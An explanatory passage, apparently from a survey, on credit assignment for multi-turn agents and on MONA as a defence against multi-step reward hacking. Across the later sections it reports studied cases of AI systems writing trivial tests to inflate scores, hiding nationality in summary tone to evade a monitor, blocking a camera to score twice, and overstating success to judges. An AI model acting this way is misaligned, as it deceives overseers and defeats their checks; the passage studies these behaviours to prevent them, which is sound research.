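In *HINT-SD*, Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the placement of a correction matters. A model read a failed attempt, identified a faulty turn and wrote a correction. The researchers then gave the agent the same correction either at the start of a new attempt or just before the faulty turn. On BFCL v3, a function-calling benchmark, the correction raised the success rate by 2.7 points when given at the start and by 8.7 points when given just before the faulty turn. On AppWorld, which simulates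 everyday apps, the gains were 0.4 and 2.2 points. Each gain is relative to an attempt from the same starting point without the correction.

They also trained agents with different methods:

| Training method | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| GRPO | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| SDPO on the whole failed attempt | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Hints at every turn | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| A hint at the first faulty turn | 36.3% | 16.5% |
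| Hints at up to three faulty turns | 41.9% | 18.5% |

Giving hints at every turn did worse than giving a hint at one well-chosen turn. The every-turn method also bases each hint only on what happened immediately after that turn, so it may miss errors whose effects appear later. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that choosing hints at random can destabilise training.

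The content of the hint also matters. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent that initially succeeded in 27.2% of tasks. When they gave the teacher a complete successful attempt at every turn, training lowered this to 22.5%. The teacher favoured actions that matched the example, even if the agent had reached a different situation. When they gave the teacher only a short diagnosis of the turn in question, success rose to 34.9%, compared with 33.2% for GRPO, which used eight times as many attempts.

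The same diagnoses also allow a fairly direct comparison between words and numbers. Liu and colleagues converted the difference between teacher and student into one reward per turn, which kept the feedback specific to each turn but lost the detail within it. The success rate was then 31.4% in a single run, 3.5 points lower. Training the agent to copy the corrected actions reached only 29.1%. About a third of the diagnoses were wrong or empty. Copying trains the agent to reproduce every wrong correction, whereas a wrong diagnosis used as a hint only shifts the teacher's probabilities at one turn.

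The faulty turn is harder to find for some errors than others. Yeo and colleagues compared the turns their model picked as faulty with those a stronger model picked. The two models picked the same turn for 85% of explicit failures, such as a rejected tool call, but for only 57% of errors in reasoning or in keeping track of the situation. Cursor's missing tool is an explicit failure, and discarding a genuine reading is an error of reasoning. Yeo and colleagues also look for faulty turns only in failed attempts, so a bridge assessment that the engineer wrongly approved would get no hint.

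## Feedback during long tasks with tools

An agent's faulty turn is hard to find partly because there are so many turns. Suppose the bridge system searches the highway authority's archive, queries a sensor database, runs calculations and edits the maintenance record. Each turn consists of what the system writes, often including a tool call, and the result that comes back. Zhang gives these typical lengths for common benchmarks:

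| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated housework and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

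Other measurements support the figure for turns on software tasks. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early system, took an average of 15 turns on the tasks it solved. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found medians of about 40 turns for a model with 30 billion parameters and just over 70 for one with 550 billion. But the token range looks high for some agents. In *SWE-RM* (2025), which trained a model to score software repairs, 88.3% of attempts fitted within 64,000 tokens and 99.5% within 128,000.

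*SWE-Master* (2026) found that agents solved a smaller share of software problems as the number of turns rose. Reviewers therefore tend to have more to read when they need to work out why an attempt failed.

Tool use adds difficulties besides length. In a mathematics solution, nearly everything that affects the next step is on the page, but the bridge agent sees only what its queries return, and somebody may have changed the database since the last query. The agent can also take actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or overwriting the only copy of a reading.

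Some turns affect the verdict much more than others, but GRPO gives them the same advantage. For example, it treats the choice of archive, which may decide the verdict, the same as the layout of a table, which almost never does.

Developers also have no agreed test of whether a turn was right. Anyone who knows algebra can check a line of algebra, but the value of a search depends on what it finds, and people may disagree about whether the agent should have stopped to ask a question. Developers who want to score turns therefore need either another source of information or a better way to use the final results.

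### A critic that sees the answer

During training, developers often know things that the agent doesn't. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used this knowledge to score the turns of agents that work with a partner. In its programming task, the agent receives a vague description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds of conversation to find out the details. The partner is a language model that can see the reference code. Ten hidden tests then check the finished function.

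The method trains a critic, a second language model that also sees the reference code. For a turn $a_t$ of *L* tokens, the critic's score is

$$A(o_t,a_t,c)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{critic}}(a_t^{l}\mid o_t,a_t^{<l},c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^{l}\mid o_t,a_t^{<l},c)},$$

where $o_t$ is the conversation so far, *c* is the reference code and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the critic before training. The critic learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, one of which did better on the tests. Using the Bradley-Terry formula, training pushes the total score of the better attempt's turns above that of the worse attempt's turns.

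Nobody labels individual turns, but the reference code helps the critic identify which ones contributed. For example, if the code treats empty input as a special case, the critic can recognise that a question about empty input was useful. The policy then writes 16 candidate messages for each turn, the critic ranks them, and DPO trains the policy to prefer those in the top half to those in the bottom half.

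Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 15,000 recorded conversations and tested it on 1,000 new tasks:

| Training | Functions that passed all ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful attempts | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole attempts | 34.4% |
| Turn scores from a critic without the reference code | 31.2% |
| Turn scores from a critic with the reference code | 40.4% |

Without the reference code, scoring each turn did worse than comparing whole attempts, so the gain depended on the critic's access to that code. In a second task, designing web pages, the full method's pages beat GPT-4o's 48.2% of the time, compared with 42.8% for DPO on whole attempts.

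The method is also sensitive to implementation details and the amount of training data. When Zhou and colleagues stopped dividing by the length of the turn, the agent's messages kept getting shorter, and its success rate fell to 3.6%. With only 3,000 training conversations, the method did worse than DPO on whole attempts, because the critic also has to be trained on that data.

Every task in this experiment had a reference solution. An assessment of a new bridge has none, but the authority could train a critic on old assessments of bridges that engineers have since reinspected. The critic's training data would then include which cracks had grown, information the agent lacks.

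### Checking each turn automatically

For some tasks, a program can work out a good next action from any position. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses such solvers to score each move in three puzzles. A move earns 1 if it is among those the solver selects, 0 if it is legal but not selected, and −1 if it is illegal. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the solver searches for the shortest solutions. In Sudoku it uses the solution and the current constraints, and in Minesweeper it calculates the chance of a mine under each square.

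At each position the model proposes four moves and learns from the differences between their scores. The training program then plays one of the highest-scoring moves, which leads the model towards positions from which it can still win. The table gives the share of puzzles that Qwen3-4B solved:

| Training | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GRPO on final results | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
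| Estimates from sampled continuations (VinePPO) | 6.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| A solver's score for each move | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| (The solver playing by itself) | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

Finer credit isn't the only possible cause of these large gains. The solver also supplies knowledge of how to play and steers the model through better positions during training. Yuan and colleagues didn't give the methods equal computing power or test whether simply imitating the solver would work as well.

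Accurate scores were important. Swapping the scores of preferred and other legal moves 20% of the time reduced success in Sokoban from 28.4% to 14.6%, not far above GRPO's 12.2%. Success was slightly higher, at 16.8%, when 40% were swapped.

They also tried a task without a solver, the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, suggested actions at each turn, and the agent earned rewards for matching them. This agent succeeded on 46.4% of new airline tasks, compared with 34.8% for GRPO, and on 55.3% of new retail tasks, compared with 43.4%. Some of this gain may come from copying the stronger model.

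The benefit was less reliable in telecom support, which was not part of the training. Average success rose slightly, from 20.2% for the untrained model to 22.5%, but the share of tasks solved in all three trials fell from 7.0% to 4.4%.

Many tasks mix turns that a program can check with turns that it can't. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) puts a separate reward on the last token of each turn. As Zhang describes the method, automatic checks score turns such as database queries and calculations, while a language model scores turns such as planning. On the bridge, a program could check the unit conversion, but a language model would have to score the decision to discard a reading. That score would be less reliable, even though the decision matters more.

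*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) points out that solver-based rewards are specific to particular tasks in controlled environments. It proposes checks written in a single formal language that would cover more open-ended work.

### Getting more from the final results

Developers without a reference solution or a solver can still compare attempts more closely. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which finds states that several attempts at the same task reached, then compares what the agent did next in each attempt.

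Suppose four of eight bridge assessments reach the same page of the sensor database. Two open the fault log, and the engineer approves both. The other two go straight to the calculations, and she approves one. If approval scores 1 and rejection scores 0, the average score from this page is 0.75. Opening the log has an advantage of 1 − 0.75 = +0.25, while skipping it has an average advantage of 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. GiGPO adds this turn-level advantage to the ordinary advantage for the whole attempt. This method resembles replaying a step, but uses attempts the developers have already collected.

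On ALFWorld, a text simulation of housework, the original GiGPO paper reports success rates of up to 90.8%. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reran GiGPO and GRPO on the same small model, with 1.5 billion parameters. GRPO succeeded in 75.8% of the tasks and GiGPO in 85.5%.

The comparison works only if different attempts reach the same state. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on this idea, treats two states as the same when the agent sees exactly the same text. That suits a simulated house, where agents keep returning to the same rooms. But states can differ even when the text is identical. An agent that has overwritten a reading may see the same archive page as one that hasn't. Two coding agents that have each made forty edits, meanwhile, will seldom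 see exactly the same text.

The usual tests of these methods are also short. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026), for instance, limited attempts to 50 turns in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, avoid the need for matching states. Their method, iStar, resembles PRIME but rewards whole turns instead of tokens, because they say token rewards make training unstable as attempts get longer. It trains a second model $\pi_\phi$ to prefer the more successful of two attempts, and the reward for a turn is

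$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)},$$

where *x* is the task, $o_{1:t}$ is what the agent has observed and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the latest saved version of the policy.

Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop, on a visual version of Sokoban, and on SOTOPIA, where agents pursue private goals in conversation. In SOTOPIA, iStar raised goal-completion scores by up to 14% when the agent talked to itself and by up to 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. GPT-4o also assigned the scores, so the result depends on how one model rates success in a conversation.

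GiGPO and iStar learn only from final results, so they can't correct an error that those results don't reflect, such as a discarded reading that the engineer never hears about. A critic or solver with more information could correct such an error.

The published results don't settle which method is best. In Zhang's audit of 42 papers on credit assignment, only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget across the methods they compared. Ten repeated the training to measure how much the results varied, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) adds that researchers still evaluate agents mainly by final success, which doesn't show whether a method gave credit to the right turns.

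At least one commercial agent did well with much simpler credit assignment. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent that can make hundreds of tool calls on a hard task. When its context fills up, the agent writes a summary and continues from it. Cursor applied the final reward to every token the agent wrote, including the summaries, so a summary that lost important information became less likely. Cursor separately penalized specific bad habits, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. It did not start inserting hints at faulty turns until the next version, Composer 2.5.

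### Mistaking luck for skill

Another approach is to have a language model read the finished record and judge each turn. The record shows what each search found, but it also shows how the attempt ended. Zhang warns that knowing the outcome isn't enough to distinguish luck from a real contribution.

A judge who knows how a move turned out may misjudge the decision behind it. Suppose the numbers on a Minesweeper board leave four equally likely arrangements of mines. Square A has a mine in one of them and square B in two, so opening A is the better guess, with a 25% risk instead of 50%. If the player opens A and hits a mine, the judge may mark that move as the mistake that lost the game. If the player opens B and survives, the judge may praise the move even though it was the worse decision.

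Yuan and colleagues' Minesweeper solver avoids this problem because it can't see the mines, so it gives the point to A in both cases. It loses about 21% of its games even though it always takes the least risky guess, so sensible moves could often be blamed for losses.

Training on final results would eventually favour A, and judging individual turns should speed up that learning. But if the judge rates turns according to the final result, the ratings add no information beyond the final score. They can even do harm if the judge blames a turn in every failed attempt, since some failures contain no bad decision.

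In the bridge example, suppose the agent has time to inspect only one of two suspect sensors. Past records suggest that the north sensor is more likely to be faulty, so the agent inspects that one. But the south sensor is the faulty one, and the verdict is wrong. Zhang distinguishes poor decisions from sensible attempts to find something out, and from cases where the agent lacked information it couldn't have obtained. Most current methods don't make these distinctions.

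One remedy is to show the judge only the information the agent had at the time. The judge would then miss errors that only outside information reveals, such as a reading the agent made up. Developers could instead give the judge facts about the situation but hide the outcome, though the facts and the outcome aren't always easy to separate. For example, SWEET-RL's critic has access to the reference code, so it may reward an agent that guessed an unstated requirement as much as one that asked about it.

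Hindsight is safer for judging how well a whole piece of work served its user, as in the experiments with simulated shoppers, than for deciding which choice deserved credit for the result.

### What human labels cost

People could judge the turns instead, but reading them takes a long time. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators checked errors that AI judges had flagged in agents' attempts. This took about 20 minutes per attempt for customer service and 30 minutes for data analysis. At those rates, checking 75,000 agent attempts, the number of solutions in PRM800K, would take 25,000 to 37,500 hours.

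Even labelling whole attempts takes a lot of human time. *OSReward* (2026) had three people judge whether each attempt at a computer task had succeeded, which took roughly 800 hours including reviews. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, collected 1,794 attempts with more than 63,000 steps. It considered fully manual labelling too expensive, so Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and two people checked each failed attempt against the full record.

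Researchers usually report how well annotators agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If two annotators agree on a share $p_o$ of the labels, and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), pairs of experts labelled every step of agents that used tools. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. A kappa of 0 means that labellers agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors on a computer, measured agreement on whether each task was complete.

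| Study | What the annotators judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentProcessBench* | Each step of a tool-using agent | 0.77 |
| *Failure as a Process* | Several labels describing how a coding attempt failed | 0.78–0.94 |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Whether a computer task was complete | 0.77–0.88 |

This agreement is much higher than the psychiatrists' agreement on mental-health answers, so reliable labels for agents' steps seem possible. But the conditions made agreement easier. Attempts in *AgentProcessBench* were short, averaging between 3 and 16 steps depending on the task and model, and the more open-ended tasks were harder to label consistently. In *Failure as a Process*, both annotators started from the same AI draft, which may have made their answers more similar.

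Agreement also tends to be lower about the process than about the outcome. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared automatic judges with people and found this difference in all three of its settings.

*CUARewardBench* (2025) suggests that annotators can save effort by labelling only the steps that matter most. Its annotators did this for computer tasks, and their labels included bad steps in successful attempts and good steps in failed ones. They didn't mark every redundant action, because such actions did much less harm than wrong ones and were harder to identify reliably. In the bridge example, an engineer could skip the formatting and concentrate on the choice of reports and the discarded reading.

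### When AI judges give too much credit

AI judges cost far less, and they can be consistent. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for labelling agents' steps, reports that two models gave the same label 91% of the time (kappa 0.82). But two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

An agent can make its work sound more successful than it was. For example, it may greet a customer, explain a plan and confirm a booking that the system rejected. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such accounts misled a judge on τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark. The judge passed 17.3% of failed attempts when given general instructions, and 11.5% when given a rubric developed from attempts whose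 true results were known.

That is a reduction of about a third, although the paper describes it as roughly half. The whole difference comes from three attempts, and the same 7-billion-parameter model served as both agent and judge. The study is therefore weak evidence that the new rubric is better, but it shows a failure that step-level judging could repeat many times in one attempt. Zhou and colleagues found a related problem when they used an untrained language model to compare turns: the length and format of a message easily skewed its judgments of whether the message helped.

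Quinn and colleagues argue that wrongly passing an attempt is worse than wrongly failing one, because the first puts a broken agent into use and the second usually leads to a retry. People pass failed attempts too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, an expert rechecked 30 apparently successful attempts from another dataset and rejected eight. In one of the eight, the agent had to find an item with a picture of a desktop screenshot but chose a mobile screenshot.

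### Training the next model or stopping this one

Suppose the bridge agent overwrites the raw sensor readings with its own cleaned-up version at turn 12. If someone marks that turn as an error the next day, the label can help train the next model, but it won't restore the original readings. To save them, a person or program has to stop the action before it runs.

Developers can't count on the agent to notice a mistake in time. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, annotators marked the step that caused a failure and the later step, if any, where the agent first recognised that something had gone wrong. Some agents didn't recognise it before the attempt ended.

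False alarms matter more when feedback can halt the agent than when it is used only for training. Suppose an automatic monitor wrongly objects to 2% of harmless turns. As training labels, these mistakes add a little noise. But if the monitor can halt the agent, it will interrupt $1-0.98^{60}$, or about 70%, of harmless 60-turn attempts at least once. If it checks only the two irreversible turns in each attempt, it will interrupt about 4%.

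An intervention can also distort training. If the monitor blocks the overwrite and the agent goes on to produce a good assessment, the engineer will approve it, and GRPO will reinforce the attempt to overwrite the readings along with the rest of the run. Developers who train on such runs need to penalize turn 12 separately or leave it out of the update.

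## Approving steps before their consequences are known

Anyone who blocks an agent's action before it runs has to judge the action without seeing its consequences. Developers can also use such judgements as rewards, and some researchers think this would make models safer as well as more accurate. Ought's essay on supervising process, which argued for it on tasks without outcomes, also warned that a capable enough system will eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is the easiest way to get a high score.

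Suppose the bridge system recommends moving a sensor away from the growing crack. Two years later the sensor shows no change, so the system's prediction of "safe for two years" looks right. A reward based on the sensor's record would reinforce the recommendation. If the reward depended only on the engineer's opinion of the move before it was made, it would reinforce the recommendation only if she saw a good reason for it. She wouldn't have to suspect tampering, as long as she gave higher scores to steps whose purpose she understood.

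### Why step scores alone leave the incentive in place

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for each step, so a model can gain by accepting a lower score now for a higher one later. Suppose the bridge system writes a checklist for its assessment, then writes the assessment, which is scored by the share of checks it passes. The engineer also scores the checklist.

| Checklist | Score for the checklist | Score for the assessment | Total |
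|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Easy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The engineer prefers the thorough checklist, but training on the total favours the easy one. Potential-based shaping wouldn't help, because the easy checklist would still score best.

The term "process supervision" hides this problem because it has had two meanings. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), the Google DeepMind researcher David Lindner explained that some people had used it for rewarding each step separately, but it later came to mean scoring the steps and optimising the sum of their scores. Lightman and colleagues expected process supervision to be safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. But they used it to pick among finished solutions, so the model could not learn to plan for later scores.

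### Optimising one step at a time

Lindner's team proposed a method that keeps the steps separate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps to work. If $s_t$ is the situation at step *t* and $a_t$ the action, the two kinds of training maximise

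$$\text{ordinary: }\; r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>t}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big],\qquad \text{MONA: }\; r^{I}(s_t,a_t)+r^{A}(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r^{A}$ is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training optimises each action only for these two terms, but the evaluator considers later steps when setting $r^{A}$, so the model can still learn long plans if the evaluator recognises each step's value. In the checklist example, the thorough list now scores higher, at 0.8 to 0.6.

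Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent's objective gives it no incentive to use its current action to control later situations or rewards. An agent has such an incentive only if its action affects something that in turn affects its reward, and MONA leaves later rewards out of the objective. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a poor step sound useful.

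MONA can also improve on the evaluator's own work. Suppose the engineer would normally study the drawings next, which would give her a 70% chance of reaching a sound verdict. She wouldn't have thought of opening the fault log first, but she recognises that doing so would raise her chance to 80%. A system that imitated her would study the drawings, while a MONA system would open the log. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals an expert's expected reward from each point onwards, the MONA policy earns at least as much as the expert. If the approval comes from the best possible policy, MONA finds an equally good one.

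The engineer can score the steps weeks after the system takes them, so the system doesn't have to wait for her approval at each one. Her scores can still count as approval in advance, provided that they don't depend on what the steps led to. MONA therefore restricts what the evaluator may know.

### What happened in the experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In the first two, both methods used the same rewards, so the only difference was whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

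In the coding environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but it wasn't told to check whether they covered the whole problem. This score counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. For example, every test might have 0 as its answer, so a program that always returned 0 would pass them all. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests. The result held across ten training runs for each method.

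This result partly depends on the grader. Filan pointed out that easy tests are correct too, so a grader that checked only correctness wouldn't lead MONA to favour better ones. Lindner replied that the grader probably also favoured comprehensive tests slightly, as a person might. The researchers didn't test a grader that ignored coverage. In the bridge case, MONA would remove the system's incentive to write an easy checklist, but the engineer would still have to prefer a thorough one.

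In the second environment, the model summarised each loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised the summary if it revealed nationality.

With ordinary training, the model made nearly perfect decisions and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. But changing only the nationality on an application often changed the decision. The model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The MONA model scored about 70%, the best possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

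The monitor's score seems to have contributed little. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed it, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information. The experiment is good evidence that rewards for later steps can teach a model to hide information in earlier ones, but it provides little evidence of how well approval can guide a model. More generally, *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) found that rewarding written reasoning for looking acceptable can make it a poorer guide to what the model is doing.

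The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid on which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can then push both boxes into the hole and score twice. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't. The approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended, so the experiment tested whether an agent can follow good approval, not whether people can supply it.

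### Replacing perfect approval with a learned model

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), independent researcher Heath tried more realistic approval. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to cheating. The approval for each move was the difference between the two predictions.

| Behaviour | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
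|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scores once, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns come from data the original researchers released, so they don't independently replicate that result. In the third column, the agent didn't cheat, but it seldom completed the task. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most configurations only once. With longer training, the agent might have learned to complete the task or to cheat.

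The learned approval also needed examples of cheating, whereas MONA is meant for cases in which the evaluator can't recognise cheating. Heath's result shows how hard it can be to turn approval into useful training, but it doesn't test MONA's main promise. Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that the original team had hoped for a realistic demonstration and hadn't achieved one, and Heath's small grid doesn't provide one either.

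### How outcome rewards can return

Approval stops protecting against multi-step hacks if it depends on what the steps achieve. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of a model and based the approval on that model's loan decision. They trained the agent one step at a time, but it again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, because the tone influenced the fixed model's decision.

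For the same reason, MONA rules out step labels from sampled continuations, such as *Math-Shepherd*'s. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, which for the bridge might look like this, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the engineer decides whether to approve a step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Asks whether it would help her finish the task herself | Rejects good steps that she couldn't follow up |
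| Predicts how useful it would be if the system continued | Misses benefits that she can't foresee |
| Asks a prediction market or a research team | They may foresee a good score without noticing a bad method |
| Finishes the task herself and scores the result | The step may steer her into completing a bad plan |
| Lets the system finish in a simulator and scores the result | Rewards any plan that fools the simulator |
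| Waits for the real result | Gives the same incentives as ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, and used it in the coding and loan experiments.

This conflicts with some of the advice from research on accuracy. Cheng, Palandye and their colleagues found benefits in combining step scores with rewards for final answers. MONA still allows some rewards for results. In the coding environment, the tests scored the final program, but that score didn't affect the model's reward for writing the tests. Combining the two kinds of reward becomes a problem when the result also determines the reward for earlier steps.

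Developers can allow some of this on purpose by optimising over several steps at once. In Camera Dropbox, optimising over more steps made cheating more likely, but it also helped the agent complete the task when the approval was noisy. Developers face a similar choice about the size of each step. Lindner suggests making steps as large as possible without letting the model do catastrophic harm within one. For a research agent, that might mean judging an hour's work instead of a day's. He notes that RLHF is already close to MONA in this respect, since developers usually optimise a single response and not a whole conversation. Approval in advance can therefore apply to a fairly large piece of work, as long as training excludes the rewards from later steps.

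### Would the system be capable enough?

MONA gives up some performance by design, because it doesn't maximise the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this loss with move 37 of the program AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. An evaluator who couldn't foresee its value wouldn't have approved it.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this approach would lose much more than a few strokes of genius. He accepts that an earlier version of the idea solves the narrow problem of real-world consequences training a model to seek power, but he doubts that such a system could get anything significant done.

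Byrnes's main reason is that the evaluator lacks the system's knowledge of the project. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes an email asking a bolt supplier how hot its steel gets during tempering. That could be the right question, but the evaluator may need to know a great deal about the design to see why. Because the AI's only goal is her approval of this step, she also has to distinguish the useful email from perhaps a million similar, reasonable ones that wouldn't advance the project. Byrnes thinks the problem would be especially serious for steps that gather information, because their value is hard to explain to an outsider.

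Byrnes also warns against comparing the system to an employee who doesn't care about the company, because even that employee knows the boss will be there next week. A MONA system is more like someone who believes that the world will end as soon as they press Send, and that the boss will then judge the email without sending it.

The usual reply is that judging a step is easier than thinking of it. Lindner says he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent though he wouldn't have come up with it himself. The system can also explain its reasons, but Farquhar and colleagues accept that explanations make it easier for the system to mislead the evaluator within one step. Byrnes expects explanations to drift towards manipulation wherever the evaluator can't check them, although he considers this much less dangerous than a plan to escape human control.

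An evaluator's occasional mistakes need not ruin a task. In the comments on a companion post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also titled *MONA*, one of the method's developers gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. If the evaluator carelessly approves a click on "Menu", she can approve going back at the next step and then a click on "Book". The agent might be inefficient, but it could still book the table. The developer would also let the evaluator see the immediate effect of each click, which should prevent many simple errors.

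These replies are convincing for short tasks whose progress is easy to see. They don't yet answer Byrnes's objection about long projects, where the evaluator may need days to learn what the system knows. The coding experiment doesn't settle the objection either, because it had only two steps and Byrnes accepts that the method may not reduce the capability of current AI and may even increase it. In *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), published after the MONA results, he still rules the method out mainly because he expects it to limit capability.

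Filan suggests that developers could measure how much this kind of approval limits performance by training a Go program one move at a time, using the judgement of a good amateur-level program as the approval, and seeing how much better than the amateur program it became. He is more hopeful about Go than the move 37 example suggests, because Lee took the move seriously once he saw it, and Filan thinks looking about ten moves ahead is often enough to see the point of a strange opening move.

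### When the evaluator imagines the wrong future

An evaluator who predicts consequences can also be misled by her prediction. Filan describes an objection the researcher Richard Ngo raised in 2020. An AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the evaluator imagines the finished book selling well. She approves the paragraph without realising that the book would succeed as propaganda for AI. The AI has then earned a reward for starting a plan that she wouldn't endorse if she understood it.

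Lindner accepts that such a plan could score well under MONA, but thinks training is unlikely to find it, because the first step usually looks odd and the model gets no extra reward for the later ones. Filan replies that the danger arises if the engineer foresees that a step would improve the record but not why. This could happen if the system proposed hiring a contractor whose fee depended on a good record, since she could expect the contractor to succeed without knowing how. With the sensor, she would have no reason to approve the move if she didn't foresee the improvement, and she would reject it if she foresaw both the improvement and the reason for it.

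Byrnes raises a different problem, which better approval might not solve. To predict what the engineer will approve, the system has to predict what she expects to happen, which is related to what will really happen. It might therefore come to want long-term results, even though training rewards only the next step. Those wants could stay hidden until the system had a chance to act on them. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that MONA can't rule this out. They claim only that its training doesn't reward a model for plans aimed at such results.

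In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA yet, because developers could still detect and fix reward hacking in the systems of the time. Cheating has since become a more pressing concern. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents often write programs that fit only the tests, or exploit the tests themselves, sometimes despite instructions not to. MONA wouldn't prevent all of this, since an agent can write such a program in a single step. Some models did so in the coding experiment, and Farquhar's team discouraged it by penalising long programs.

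### Judging in advance and in hindsight

Feedback after the consequences has the opposite weakness. It can correct the evaluator's wrong predictions, but it rewards whatever made the result look good. In the bridge example, suppose that feedback in hindsight comes from the sensor's record after two years:

| What happens | Approval in advance | Feedback in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| The crack speeds up, though the engineer expected steady growth | Rewards the wrong estimate | Penalises the wrong estimate |
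| A careful assessment fails because of an event that nobody could foresee | Rewards the careful work | Penalises the careful work |
| The system has the sensor moved, for no reason that the engineer can see | Gives the move a low score | Rewards the move |
| The system has the sensor moved, and the engineer wrongly thinks this is routine | May reward the move | Rewards the move |

Simulated hindsight can keep a chatbot from being rewarded for misleading a customer in a single conversation, as in the shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a single-step problem. They expect hindsight to be riskier when a system can influence the result over several steps, and would rather help evaluators judge individual steps better.

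The engineer can still learn from consequences without using them to reward the system. If crack growth sped up on bridges that people assessed years ago, she can withhold approval from the next estimate that assumes a constant growth rate. The system would gain nothing by moving sensors, because its reward wouldn't depend on how its own bridge turned out.

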